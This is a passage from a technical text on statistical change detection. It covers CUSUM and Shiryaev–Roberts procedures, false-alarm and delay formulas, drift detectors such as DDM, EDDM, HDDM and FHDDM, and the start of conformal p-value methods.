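When nothing changes, W keeps resetting to zero. After each reset, the expected value of e^S, with S summed from that reset, stays at 1. The probability that the sum reaches h before the next reset is therefore at most e^(−h), because a higher probability would push that expected value above 1. A false alarm thus takes at least e^h such attempts on average, and each uses at least one observation, so the average run length (ARL) is at least e^h. After the change, the sum climbs by I per observation on average, so it needs roughly h/I observations to reach h. Wang and Xie derive both results for independent scores.

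Exact formulas are available in continuous time, where a Brownian motion, a continuous random path, replaces the sum of separate scores. For a mean shift of μ standard deviations,

ARL = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1) and delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1).

Before the change, W drifts down at the rate μ²/2, has variance μ² per unit of time and cannot go below zero. For a smooth function φ with φ′(0) = 0, the expected value of φ(W) grows at the average of (μ²/2)(φ″ − φ′). Choosing φ(w) = e^w − w − 1 makes this rate μ²/2. Since φ(W) starts at 0 and equals φ(h) at the alarm, φ(h) = (μ²/2) × ARL. After the change, W drifts up, and φ(w) = e^(−w) + w − 1 gives the delay in the same way. *Detection of two-sided alternatives in a Brownian motion model* (Hadjiliadis and Poor, 2007) uses a more general version of these formulas for a monitor that runs two CUSUMs, one for rises and one for falls.

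| Margin h | ARL for μ = 1 | Delay for μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 32 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 285 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 2,177 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 44,031 | 18.0 |

Once h is above about 3, each further unit multiplies the ARL by roughly e and adds 1/I observations to the delay, which is two observations for μ = 1. Doubling h from 5 to 10 makes false alarms about 155 times rarer, while the delay rises only from 8 to 18 observations. The delay formula assumes that W is zero when the change occurs, which is the worst case because W reaches h sooner if it starts higher. Pollak's and Lorden's measures of delay therefore agree for CUSUM.

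### Comparison with exact tables

Because real scores arrive one at a time, the sum usually jumps past the threshold. A continuous path has no such overshoot, and *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) uses this fact to evaluate CUSUM exactly at the moment of the alarm. For separate normal scores, *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) solves the equations numerically. With μ = 1 and h = 5.07, it reports an ARL of 999 and a delay of 10.25 observations. (This delay, like the others in this section, counts an alarm at the change point itself as one.) The continuous-time formulas give 307 and 8.2. A standard correction due to Siegmund adds 1.17μ to h before applying the formulas, which brings them to about 1,010 and 10.5.

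The uncorrected formulas are therefore unreliable for choosing h, but they give a good estimate of the delay at a given ARL. The next table compares the delay from the formula at each ARL with the delay that Moustakides and colleagues computed. The formula's delay is calculated with the h that gives that ARL in the continuous-time formula. The last column is the leading term of the theoretical lower bound on the delay.

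| Shift μ | ARL | Computed delay | Continuous-time delay | log(ARL)/I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 921 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 605 | 605 | 1,842 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 36.8 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 48.6 | 49.1 | 73.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 18.4 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, raising the ARL from 100 to 1,000 adds fewer than five observations to the delay, compared with about 44 for the fixed limit on single scores.

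Tables for quality control often use a different scale. For example, the tables in the statistics package SAS list ARLs by h, k and the size of the shift. Their k is the amount subtracted from each standardised score, so it corresponds to μ/2. Their h is in standard deviations, so it equals the h of this section divided by μ.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

In 1971, Lorden proved that, for monitors with an ARL of at least γ, the smallest possible worst-case delay is approximately log(γ)/I when γ is large, and that CUSUM achieves it. In 1986, Moustakides strengthened this by proving that, for every γ above 1, no monitor with an ARL of at least γ has a smaller worst-case delay by Lorden's measure than the CUSUM whose ARL is exactly γ. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) credits Shiryaev (1996) and Beibel (1996) with the corresponding result for a Brownian motion whose drift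 changes.

The table seems to contradict Lorden's result, because every computed delay is below log(ARL)/I. The result concerns only the ratio of the two, which approaches 1 as the ARL grows, and it can do so slowly. When h is large, the continuous-time formulas combine to give

delay ≈ (log(ARL × I) − 1)/I.

For μ = 1, this is 3.4 observations below the leading term at any large ARL. For μ = 0.1, the leading term is still three times the delay at an ARL of 10,000, so it predicts the delay for a small shift poorly. It better predicts how much the delay grows as the ARL increases. For μ = 1, raising the ARL from 100 to 10,000 adds 9.2 observations to the leading term and 9.0 to the computed delay.

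Lorden also bounded the overshoot, which guarantees that the average delay grows at most linearly with the threshold h. As *Beyond boundaries* explains, the average overshoot of a sum with positive drift is at most E[(Z⁺)²]/E[Z] at any threshold, where Z is one increment and Z⁺ is Z with negative values replaced by zero. For μ = 1, this bound is about 2.1 and the sum climbs by an average of 0.5 per observation, so the average delay is at most about 2h + 4.2.

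Both theorems assume that the scores are independent and that f₀ and f₁ are known exactly. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) adds two technical conditions for Moustakides's result. Any outcome that is impossible under one distribution must be impossible under the other, and the likelihood ratio must not take any single value with positive probability. A stream of zeros and ones violates the second condition. Conformal versions of CUSUM do not require the distributions to be known.

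### The Page–Hinkley test

Few operators know f₀ and f₁. The Page–Hinkley test, a common choice in software for data streams, replaces the known mean with the running mean x̄ᵢ of the scores so far. It adds up xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ and raises an alarm when the total exceeds its own running minimum by more than λ. To detect a fall in the mean, it adds up x̄ᵢ − xᵢ − δ instead. The slack δ makes the total drift down when nothing has changed. If the scores are normal with standard deviation σ and the running mean is close to the true one, the test is a CUSUM designed for a shift of 2δ, with h = 2δλ/σ².

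CapyMOA, a library for learning from streams, uses δ = 0.005 and λ = 50 by default and raises no alarms before observation 30. The R function *hcp_page_hinkley* has the same defaults. Their effect depends on the scale of the scores. For a stream that records a classifier's errors as ones and its correct predictions as zeros, with an error rate of 10%, σ² is 0.09 and h is 5.6, and the continuous-time formula gives an ARL of about 450,000. For errors in minutes with a standard deviation of 2, as at the courier firm, h is only 0.125 and the ARL is about 650. The same defaults would therefore give about 700 times as many false alarms on the second stream as on the first.

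*Change Detection Examples*, a tutorial for Menelaus, another drift-detection library, instead sets δ to 0.01 and λ to 15. In its CUSUM example, several alarms occur during the artificial drift and one apparently false alarm occurs after it. The tutorial suggests that the threshold may be too sensitive for the new regime.

The running mean includes scores from after the change, so it gradually moves toward the new level. Suppose the true mean rises by d after n stable observations. Ignoring noise and the optional forgetting factor, which gives old scores less weight, the total rises by about n·d·ln(1 + k/n) − δk over the next k observations. Under the default settings, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 30% takes about 260 observations to detect after 10,000 stable ones, but about 1,800 after only 100. A rise from 10% to 20% needs at least 244 stable observations beforehand. With fewer,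 the running mean gets too close to the new error rate before the total reaches the threshold of 50, and only a chance run of errors would cause an alarm.

*A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, 2020) studies a monitor that compares the average before every possible change point with the average after it. For a shift of κ after n observations, with noise of scale σ and a probability of false alarm (PFA) of at most α, the monitor's delay is of order (σ²/κ²)log(n/α). Like Lorden's log(γ)/I, this is a logarithm divided by the squared size of the shift. The guarantee holds only if n is itself at least a constant times (σ²/κ²)log(n/α), so there must be enough observations before the change to establish the old mean. The paper proves that some requirement of this kind is hard to avoid when the old mean is unknown. Unlike CUSUM, the monitor also has to re-examine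 past observations at every step.

### The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

CUSUM uses only the starting point with the most evidence. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Shiryaev and Roberts developed independently in the 1960s, adds up the likelihood ratios for all starting points. With Λᵢ = e^(zᵢ), its statistic is

R_n = Σ_{k=1}^{n} Λ_k Λ_{k+1} ⋯ Λ_n, or equivalently R_n = (1 + R_{n−1})Λ_n with R₀ = 0,

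and it raises an alarm when R_n reaches a threshold A.

*On Robustness of the Shiryaev–Roberts Change-Point Detection Procedure under Parameter Misspecification* (Du, Polunchenko and Sokolov, 2015) compares R_n to a savings account that receives one dollar every period and earns interest at the rate Λ_n − 1. Before a change, the average interest rate is zero, so the expected balance after n periods is n dollars. After a change, the average rate is positive and the balance grows much faster. In the delivery example, R is 2.3 at delivery 7 and then rises to 9.0, 44.7 and 124.

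The account also gives a way to set A. When nothing changes, the expected balance equals the expected number of deposits, even at the moment of the alarm. The balance is then at least A, and the expected number of deposits is the ARL, so the ARL is also at least A. This bound holds for any pair of known distributions, but it is somewhat conservative because the balance can overshoot A. For μ = 1, Du and colleagues get an ARL of 1,001 from a threshold of 560.

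Which procedure is faster depends on when the change comes. Moustakides and colleagues compared the procedures' worst-case and stationary delays. The stationary delay is the average delay when the change comes after a long series of false alarms and restarts. The table shows their results for an ARL of 1,000.

| Shift μ | Worst case, CUSUM | Worst case, Shiryaev–Roberts | Stationary, CUSUM | Stationary, Shiryaev–Roberts |
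|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 819 | 955 | 683 | 485 |
| 0.1 | 243 | 299 | 206 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 30.6 | 34.1 | 28.0 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 9.6 |

CUSUM is better in the worst case, as Moustakides's theorem requires, but Shiryaev–Roberts is better for late changes. Pollak and Tartakovsky proved in 2009 that no procedure with the same ARL has a smaller stationary delay than Shiryaev–Roberts. For shifts of half a standard deviation or more, the two procedures' stationary delays differ by less than one observation. Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay (2012), in *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity*, ran both procedures on real network traffic that contained a faint attack. Shiryaev–Roberts detected the attack sooner, and the paper recommends it over CUSUM for network security. One attack is weak evidence for a general recommendation, though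 the result agrees with the theory for a small, late change.

### When the assumed shift is wrong

If an operator designs a CUSUM for a shift of μ and the true shift is θ, the sum changes by μ(θ − μ/2) per observation on average. It climbs only if the true shift is more than half the assumed one. With r = 1 − 2θ/μ, the general continuous-time formula for the expected time to an alarm is

(2/(μ²r²))(e^(rh) − rh − 1),

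which becomes h²/μ² when the true shift is exactly half the assumed one.

| True shift θ (assumed shift 1) | Expected time to alarm, h = 5 | Expected time to alarm, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 285 | 44,031 |
| 0.25 | 69 | 1,139 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 6.4 |

Doubling the margin roughly doubles the delay for a shift of 1 or 2, quadruples it for a shift of 0.5 and multiplies it by 16 for a shift of 0.25. The favourable trade-off, in which run length grows exponentially with the margin while delay grows only linearly, therefore applies only to shifts larger than half the assumed one.

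Du and colleagues found a similar pattern for Shiryaev–Roberts. At an ARL of 10,000, a procedure designed for a shift of 1 took 65 observations on average to detect a shift of 0.5, compared with 45 for one designed for 0.5. For a true shift of 0.2, it took 794 observations, compared with 191 for one designed for 0.2. Assuming too small a shift added less delay. A procedure designed for 0.5 took 16.9 observations to detect a shift of 1, compared with 14.2 for one designed for 1. The increases were smaller at an ARL of 100, where designing for 1 instead of 0.5 raised the delay for a shift of 0.5 by 10%.

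*Change Detection Algorithms* suggests designing for the smallest shift of interest, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, gives k = 0.5 as a common default, which corresponds to a shift of one standard deviation. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) procedure avoids the choice by also searching for the size of shift that best fits the data. Wang and Xie note that its computation usually grows with the length of the stream. Restricting the search to a recent window prevents this growth, but the window must cover at least log(γ)/I observations for the smallest shift of interest. For an ARL of 10,000 and a smallest shift of 0.5, that is 74 observations.

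An error in the assumed mean before the change can be worse. If the true mean is a quarter of a standard deviation above the assumed one, the row for 0.25 gives the ARL, because the error affects the statistic in the same way as a shift of that size. At h = 10, the operator would expect 44,031 observations between false alarms on average but get 1,139.

Assuming too high a baseline delays detection. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) tested a CUSUM on streams of zeros and ones, with both assumed rates 0.1 above the true ones. At every combination of rates tested, it was substantially slower to detect the change than a method that needs neither rate. If the rate changes from 0.3 to 0.6 but the CUSUM assumes a change from 0.4 to 0.7, the sum rises by only 0.06 per observation on average after the change, compared with 0.19 if the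 assumed rates are correct.

### Slow drifts and correlated scores

A slow drift starts as a shift smaller than the monitor is designed to detect. Suppose the mean rises by c standard deviations per observation. Without noise, the sum falls until the mean has risen by μ/2, which takes μ/(2c) observations, and then takes another √(2h/(μc)) observations to climb by h. For μ = 1, h = 5 and c = 0.01, the alarm comes after 50 + 32 = 82 observations, when the mean has risen by 0.82 standard deviations. Noise tends to make the alarm come earlier. The R package *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) numerically calculates the run length under such a drift for both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts.

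Correlation between scores reduces the ARL more, because it makes high scores arrive in clusters. Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. Over long stretches, the sum then has three times the variance it would have with independent scores. If v is this factor, the continuous-time approximation gives an ARL of (2v/μ²)(e^(h/v) − h/v − 1). For μ = 1 and h = 10, the ARL falls from 44,031 with independent scores to about 140. Even a correlation of 0.2, for which v = 1.5, reduces it to about 2,300.

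Raising h to about 27 restores the original ARL for a correlation of 0.5, but it also increases the delay from 18 observations to 47. The alternative is to include the correlation in the model. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016) gives CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts in this form, with each likelihood ratio conditional on all earlier observations. Wang and Xie report that Lorden's log(γ)/I still holds for dependent data if the average log-likelihood ratio converges to a constant, which replaces I. In this example, the constant is μ²/6 instead of μ²/2. At very large ARLs, even a correct model needs about three times as many observations as for independent data, because each correlated score adds less evidence.

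## Error rates compared with the best rate so far

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which, unlike CUSUM, doesn't require the distribution of the scores before or after the change. DDM tracks a classifier's error rate, the share of its predictions so far that were wrong, and checks how many standard deviations it is above the lowest rate recorded. Measuring the margin in standard deviations adjusts it to the length of the stream. DDM requires the correct answer soon after each prediction, which many deployed models never get.

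### How the Drift Detection Method works

The score is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. After observation i, DDM takes these steps:

1. It computes the error rate p, which is the number of errors so far divided by i, and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. If p + s is lower than ever before, it stores the current values as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s ≥ p_min + 2·s_min, it issues a warning and starts to save the incoming examples.
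4. If p + s ≥ p_min + 3·s_min, it raises an alarm. The classifier learns a new model from the examples since the warning, and DDM clears its records and starts again.

If p + s falls back below the warning level before reaching the alarm level, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model. The saved examples are meant to come mostly from the new distribution, to avoid training the new model on outdated data.

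Gama and colleagues describe the two levels as 95% and 99% confidence. The left-hand side already includes one standard deviation, so while s is still close to s_min, the error rate has to rise by only about one standard deviation for a warning and two for an alarm.

DDM waits for 30 observations because it relies on the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, which is poor for small samples. It must also wait to record the minimum, because a correct first prediction would otherwise set p_min and s_min to zero, and the alarm level would be zero for the rest of the stream.

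### A jump from 10% to 30%

Suppose the courier firm counts a prediction as wrong when it misses by more than a set number of minutes. The error rate is 10% for 1,000 deliveries, and then a bridge closure raises it to 30%. Assume for now that errors arrive at exactly these rates. At the change point, p_min is 0.10 and s_min is √(0.09/1,000) = 0.0095, which puts the warning level at 0.119 and the alarm level at 0.128. After another 104 deliveries, p is 0.1188 and s is 0.0097. DDM raises an alarm because their sum, 0.1286, exceeds the alarm level.

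| Quiet observations before the change | Observations until the warning | Observations until the alarm | Examples for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 43 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 104 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 152 | 308 | 157 |
| 100,000 | 476 | 957 | 482 |

The delay grows because p is an average over the whole stream. After n quiet observations, each new one raises p by about 0.2/n. The rise needed for an alarm also shrinks, but more slowly, as 2·s_min = 0.6/√n. Dividing the needed rise by the rise per observation gives a delay of about 3√n observations, so a quiet period 100 times as long makes the delay about ten times as long. For a CUSUM given both error rates, the delay does not depend on the length of the quiet period. At an average run length (ARL) of 10,000, the leading term of that delay, log(ARL)/I, is 60 observations for this change.

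A short quiet period also makes small rises in the error rate harder to detect. After 100 observations, the alarm level is 19%, so a rise from 10% to 15% would trigger an alarm only by chance. After 10,000 observations, the alarm level is 10.9%, and the same rise would eventually trigger one.

DDM can also miss a change while the model is still learning. Gama and colleagues assume that a learning model's error rate falls as long as the distribution stays the same. Suppose a model gets 30% of its first 1,000 predictions wrong and 10% of the next 1,000. Its lifetime error rate is 20% and falling. If a change then doubles the current rate from 10% to 20%, the lifetime rate stops falling but does not rise, so DDM does not signal a change.

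### When the stored minimum is a lucky low

Real error rates fluctuate, and DDM stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest. The error rate at that point tends to be low by chance, so a return to the ordinary rate can look like a rise.

If a stream's error rate is always 10% and DDM stores its minimum at observation 100, when the model has made only four errors, then p_min is 0.04, s_min is 0.0196 and the alarm level is 0.099. Since p approaches 0.10 in the long run, a false alarm is certain unless a lower minimum replaces this one, and a lower minimum would usually reduce the alarm level further. The chance of four or fewer errors in 100 observations is 2.4%. With five errors, the alarm level is 0.115, so a false alarm also requires more errors than expected later, such as 46 in the next 400 observations instead of 40. However, the warning level is 0.094, so a false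 warning is certain.

In the extreme case, the first 30 predictions are all correct, so both stored values are zero and the next error triggers an alarm. Under the rule as Gama and colleagues write it, even another correct prediction triggers one, because p + s = 0 meets the condition. The chance of such a start is 4% at an error rate of 10% and 74% at an error rate of 1%, so with a 30-observation start, DDM is least reliable for the most accurate models.

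False alarms become rarer later in the stream. Once the normal approximation holds, chance dips in the error rate and the margin both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The chance of a first false alarm, given none before, is therefore roughly the same between observations 1,000 and 2,000 as between 10,000 and 20,000, which makes it about ten times lower per observation in the later period.

### A constant false-alarm rate

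Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, criticised DDM and similar methods because the user generally can't control the rate of false alarms. They give the example of a detector that reports five changes in 500 observations. All five may be false if the detector raises a false alarm every 100 observations on average, but most are probably real if it raises one every 5,000, and a DDM user doesn't know which rate applies.

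A remedy called ECDD still uses the lifetime error rate p to estimate the old level, but compares it with a recent average instead of a stored minimum. The recent average is Z = 0.8 × (previous Z) + 0.2 × (new score), so each score's weight falls by a fifth with every new observation. ECDD raises an alarm when Z exceeds p by more than L standard deviations of Z. It issues a warning at half that distance.

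The L needed for a chosen ARL depends on the error rate. Ross and colleagues found it by simulation for many error rates and fitted a polynomial, so the program can update L whenever p changes. For an ARL of 400 and an error rate of 10%, the polynomial gives L = 3.36. The standard deviation of Z is 0.1, so the alarm level is 0.436. Starting from Z = 0.10, two errors in a row raise Z to 0.42, and a third raises it to 0.54, above the alarm level. After a change to 30% errors, Z averages 0.30, and a single error from there raises it to 0.44 and triggers an alarm. The length of the period before the change hardly matters, except that a longer one gives a better estimate of the old error rate.

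Ross and colleagues compared ECDD with two detectors other than DDM and found similar classification accuracy. However, the other two had to be retuned for every dataset. Settings that gave one of them an ARL of 600 on one artificial stream gave an ARL of only 285 on another with the same classifier. The experiments also show why the ARL should suit the stream. With a nearest-neighbour classifier and a change after 50 observations, ECDD reached 65% accuracy at an ARL of 100 and 61% at an ARL of 600. When the change came after 200 observations, the longer ARL was slightly better, at 73% against 72%, because false alarms had more time to make the classifier discard useful data.

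### Variants that store a different extreme

Several later methods keep DDM's comparison with the best value so far but store different quantities. The table applies each method to the jump in error rate from 10% to 30%, again ignoring random variation, and shows how its delay changes with the length of the quiet period. The delays can't be used to rank the methods, because their margins allow different numbers of false alarms. The HDDM row uses that method's test of plain averages at a significance level of 0.001, and the FHDDM row uses a window of 100 predictions at the same level.

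| Method | Stored extreme | Fault it addresses | Delay after 1,000 quiet observations | Delay after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | Lowest error rate plus one standard deviation | – | 104 | 308 |
| EDDM | Largest average distance between errors plus two standard deviations | Poor detection of gradual changes | 107 | 1,070 |
| RDDM | As DDM, over a limited history | Slow response after a long quiet period | 63 | 192 |
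| HDDM | Lowest average, with a margin that needs no normal approximation | Dependence on the normal approximation | 95 | 88 |
| FHDDM | Highest accuracy in a sliding window | Slow response of the lifetime average | 93 | 93 |

EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method of 2006, is meant to detect gradual changes better than DDM. It counts the observations between consecutive errors. According to scikit-multiflow's *EDDM* page, it tracks the average of these counts plus two standard deviations and stores the maximum of this sum. It issues a warning when the current sum falls below 95% of the maximum and an alarm when it falls below 90%.

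Because this percentage is fixed, the average has to fall by a full 10% after a long quiet period, however precisely EDDM has estimated it, so the delay grows in proportion to n instead of √n. Early in the stream, chance alone often produces a 10% fall. At an error rate of 10%, the random variation of EDDM's statistic is about 22% of its value after 30 errors, 12% after 100 and 4% after 1,000. This fits the warning in *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet, 2017) that EDDM may raise frequent alarms early in learning, though the paper attributes them to the short distances between errors at that stage.

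To address the slow lifetime average, the Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM) keeps DDM's statistic but limits how much history it covers (Barros, Cabral and colleagues, 2017, *RDDM*). By default, the limit is 40,000 observations, after which RDDM recomputes the error rate from the latest 7,000 (Haug, 2022, *module change_detection.tornado.rddm*). For the jump from 10% to 30%, this keeps the detection delay below about 400 observations, however long the error rate was stable beforehand. RDDM also declares a change if a warning lasts for 1,400 observations.

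Its default levels are 1.773 and 2.258 standard deviations instead of 2 and 3, so it reacts sooner but is also more likely to raise false alarms from chance fluctuations. Starting at observation 129 partly compensates for this. For a model with a 1% error rate, the later start lowers the chance of seeing no errors before monitoring begins from 74% to 27%.

HDDM replaces the normal approximation with Hoeffding's inequality. For independent scores between 0 and 1, this inequality limits the chance that an average of n scores exceeds its expected value by ε or more to exp(−2nε²), whatever the distribution. For two averages over n and k scores with the same expected value, the difference reaches

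ε = √(½(1/n + 1/k) ln(1/α))

with probability at most α. Frías-Blanco, Del-Campo-Ávila and colleagues, in *Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding’s Bounds*, offer one version with plain moving averages for sudden changes and another with weighted averages, which favour recent scores, for gradual ones. The R class *HDDM_A* implements the plain version and tracks both the minimum and the maximum of the average, so it can detect changes in either direction.

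With a jump of 0.2 and α = 0.001, the formula gives the delays of 95 and 88 observations in the table. The delay no longer grows with n, because the margin depends mainly on the number k of new observations. A longer quiet period shortens the delay slightly by making the old average more precise. However, the inequality allows for a variance of 0.25, the largest that scores between 0 and 1 can have. The variance at an error rate of 10% is only 0.09, so the margin is wider than necessary for this stream.

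CapyMOA sets α to 0.001 for alarms and 0.005 for warnings by default. According to the proof in Frías-Blanco and colleagues' supplemental material, α limits the chance of a false detection in a single comparison. It is not the false-alarm rate for the whole stream, because HDDM makes a new comparison at every observation and chooses the old average for being low.

*Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Method for Evolving Data Streams* (Pesaranghader and Viktor, 2016) introduces FHDDM, which replaces the lifetime average with the share of correct predictions in a sliding window of recent observations. The method stores the highest share so far and raises an alarm when the current share falls below that maximum by at least a margin derived from Hoeffding's inequality. For a window of w predictions and a significance level δ, the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2w)), which is 0.186 for w = 100 and δ = 0.001.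 When accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, the window's accuracy falls by 0.002 with each new observation, so the alarm comes after 93 observations, however long accuracy was stable beforehand.

A drop smaller than the margin triggers an alarm only by chance. Chance is also more likely to cause a false alarm as the stream gets longer. At a steady accuracy of 90%, a window of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.03, so the margin is six standard deviations. But a long stream will eventually include a window with only two errors, which raises the best accuracy to 98%. After that, 21 errors in a window trigger an alarm, and 21 is less than four standard deviations above the expected ten. The stored best can only rise, so FHDDM's false-alarm risk never falls during a quiet period, whereas DDM's does.

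Pesaranghader and Viktor report that their method detects changes sooner than earlier detectors, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed changes. In a 2017 paper, Pesaranghader and colleagues extend the method by running windows of different sizes side by side.

### Experiments with DDM

The 2004 experiments mainly tested whether DDM helps a classifier recover after a change. Gama and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on eight artificial datasets with 1,000 examples between changes. On STAGGER, a noise-free dataset with sudden changes, DDM reduced a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. On SINE1, where the change swaps the two classes, it reduced a decision tree's error rate from 49.0% to 8.1%. Perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers, improved much less, and on three of the eight datasets they did slightly worse with DDM. The changes were mostly large and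 the stable periods short, so the experiments could not show that DDM responds slowly after a long stable period.

The real data were 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market, and the task was to predict whether the price would be above or below its recent average. For the last day, a decision tree trained on all earlier data had an error rate of 18.7%, compared with 10.4% for one trained on the examples that DDM selected. To find the best possible result, Gama and colleagues tried 134 starting points for the training data and chose the one with the lowest error on the test day itself, which was also 10.4%. For the last week, DDM's error rate of 19.9% was close to the best possible 19.0%.

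They also ran DDM on Adult, which is census data from a single point in time and so should contain no change. DDM never raised an alarm, and they took this as evidence that it is robust to false alarms. But one run is weak evidence of how often false alarms occur. A monitor with a 50% chance of a false alarm on such a stream would also raise no alarm half the time.

*OPTWIN* (Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald, 2023), a paper that proposes another detector, reports false alarms and delays measured over 30 runs per stream, with each older method at its default settings. Each cell of the table gives the average delay in observations, followed by the average number of false alarms per run.

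| Stream | DDM | EDDM | ECDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones, gradual change | 365; 0.4 | 148; 6.3 | 117; 5.4 |
| Zeros and ones, sudden change | 65; 0.2 | 27; 6.6 | 5; 2.7 |
| STAGGER, sudden changes | 6; 0.2 | 40; 0 | 0.7; 0.5 |
| Random RBF, sudden changes | 536; 2 | 54; 11 | 72; 174 |
| AGRAWAL, sudden changes | 1,876; 0.9 | 5,370; 17 | 466; 154 |

DDM raised few false alarms on these streams, so its false alarm rate need not be high even though the method does not control it. However, it was slow to detect changes on Random RBF and AGRAWAL, and it missed 25% and 20% of them, respectively. These two streams had 100,000 observations with a change every 20,000, so the periods without a change were much longer than in the 2004 experiments. EDDM detected the gradual change in less than half the time DDM took, but it raised 17 times as many false alarms.

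ECDD raised 174 false alarms on Random RBF, about one every 575 observations. This doesn't necessarily mean that its false alarm control failed. Ross and colleagues published polynomials only for ARLs of 100, 400 and 1,000, and even an ARL of 1,000 implies about 100 false alarms in a stream of this length.

The same experiments cast doubt on accuracy as a measure of detection. On the electricity data, ECDD raised 426 alarms, more than twice as many as any other detector, and its classifier had the highest accuracy, at 86.8%, compared with 81.2% for DDM and 73.4% without a detector. Ross and colleagues had also found that the shortest ARL they tried gave the best accuracy on these data. Nobody knows whether or when the electricity data changed, and frequent retraining may improve accuracy there even when an alarm does not mark a change. DDM's good result in 2004 is therefore evidence that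 it chose useful training data, not that its alarms were correct.

### Thresholds that adjust to their results

In *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) aim for accuracy and choose the threshold accordingly. They argue that even a perfect detector, with no delay and no false alarms, may not give the best accuracy. After a very slight change, for example, the knowledge lost in retraining can reduce accuracy more than the retraining improves it.

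They also prove that the best sequence of changing thresholds is at least as accurate as the best fixed threshold. This is true almost by definition, because a fixed threshold is a sequence that never changes. The theorem does not show that a program can find a better sequence while the stream is running, so the evidence for their method comes from the experiments.

The method processes the stream in chunks. When a detector raises an alarm, three copies of the model compete over the next few chunks, with three suggested as a default:

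- One copy adapts to the chunk before the alarm. If it is the most accurate, the alarm came too late, and the method lowers the threshold to the detector's previous value.
- Another adapts to the chunk that triggered the alarm. If it wins, the threshold stays as it is.
- The remaining copy skips this adaptation. If it wins, the method treats the alarm as false and raises the threshold to just above the value that triggered it.

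The winning model becomes the one in use. The paper's main example is a stream of 58,000 flights in 58 chunks. HDDM with weighted averages raised 36 alarms on this stream, and a simple classifier that retrained after these alarms predicted delays with 48.64% accuracy. The adjustable threshold reduced the alarms to three and increased the accuracy to 58.31%.

For DDM with the same kind of classifier, accuracy improved in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and training schedule. On the electricity data, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.8% when the classifier learned from every chunk, but fell from 67.6% to 66.4% when the classifier learned only after alarms. Lu and colleagues attribute such losses to a copy that does well by chance during the short competition and moves the threshold in the wrong direction.

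The competition requires correct labels and temporarily triples the computation. An alarm counts as correct only if retraining helped, so an alarm for a real change counts as false if the old model outperforms a retrained one. This suits a program that retrains itself, but it would make the threshold less sensitive to such changes for an operator who wants to detect them. The method also doesn't set an ARL, so the expected number of false alarms is unknown.

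## False-alarm guarantees without a known distribution

CUSUM guarantees an average run length (ARL) only when the operator knows the distribution of the scores. The Drift Detection Method works without that knowledge, but its users can't tell how many false alarms to expect. Conformal methods replace each score with its rank among the scores so far. Their guarantee holds for any distribution, provided the scores are exchangeable until a shift occurs.

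### Conformal p-values

In an exchangeable stream without ties, observation n sets a record with probability 1/n, whatever the distribution. It takes every other rank among the first n scores with the same probability. The conformal p-value converts the rank into a number between 0 and 1:

p_n = (A_n + u_n·E_n)/n.

Among the first n scores, A_n counts those above score n and E_n counts those equal to it, including score n itself. The term u_n is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, which also splits ties. A p-value near 0 means that the score is among the highest so far. (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas count the scores below instead, which reverses the scale.)

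When nothing changes, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. To see why, take n scores without ties. Exchangeability makes all n! orders equally likely. Each order corresponds to exactly one sequence of ranks, because the first score has one possible rank on arrival, the second has two, the third has three, and 1 × 2 × … × n = n!. Every sequence of ranks is therefore equally likely, so the newest rank is uniform and independent of the earlier ranks. The random number u_n then spreads each rank evenly over an interval of width 1/n.

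The independence of the p-values is surprising because each one reuses all the earlier scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this independence one of the method's most unusual and powerful features, because it lets a test reuse the same data at every step without a penalty.

### A bettor's wealth

A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Before each observation, the bettor chooses a nonnegative function f that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The next p-value, p, multiplies the wealth by f(p). If the p-values are uniform, the expected factor is 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. The wealth S_n after n bets is a test martingale.

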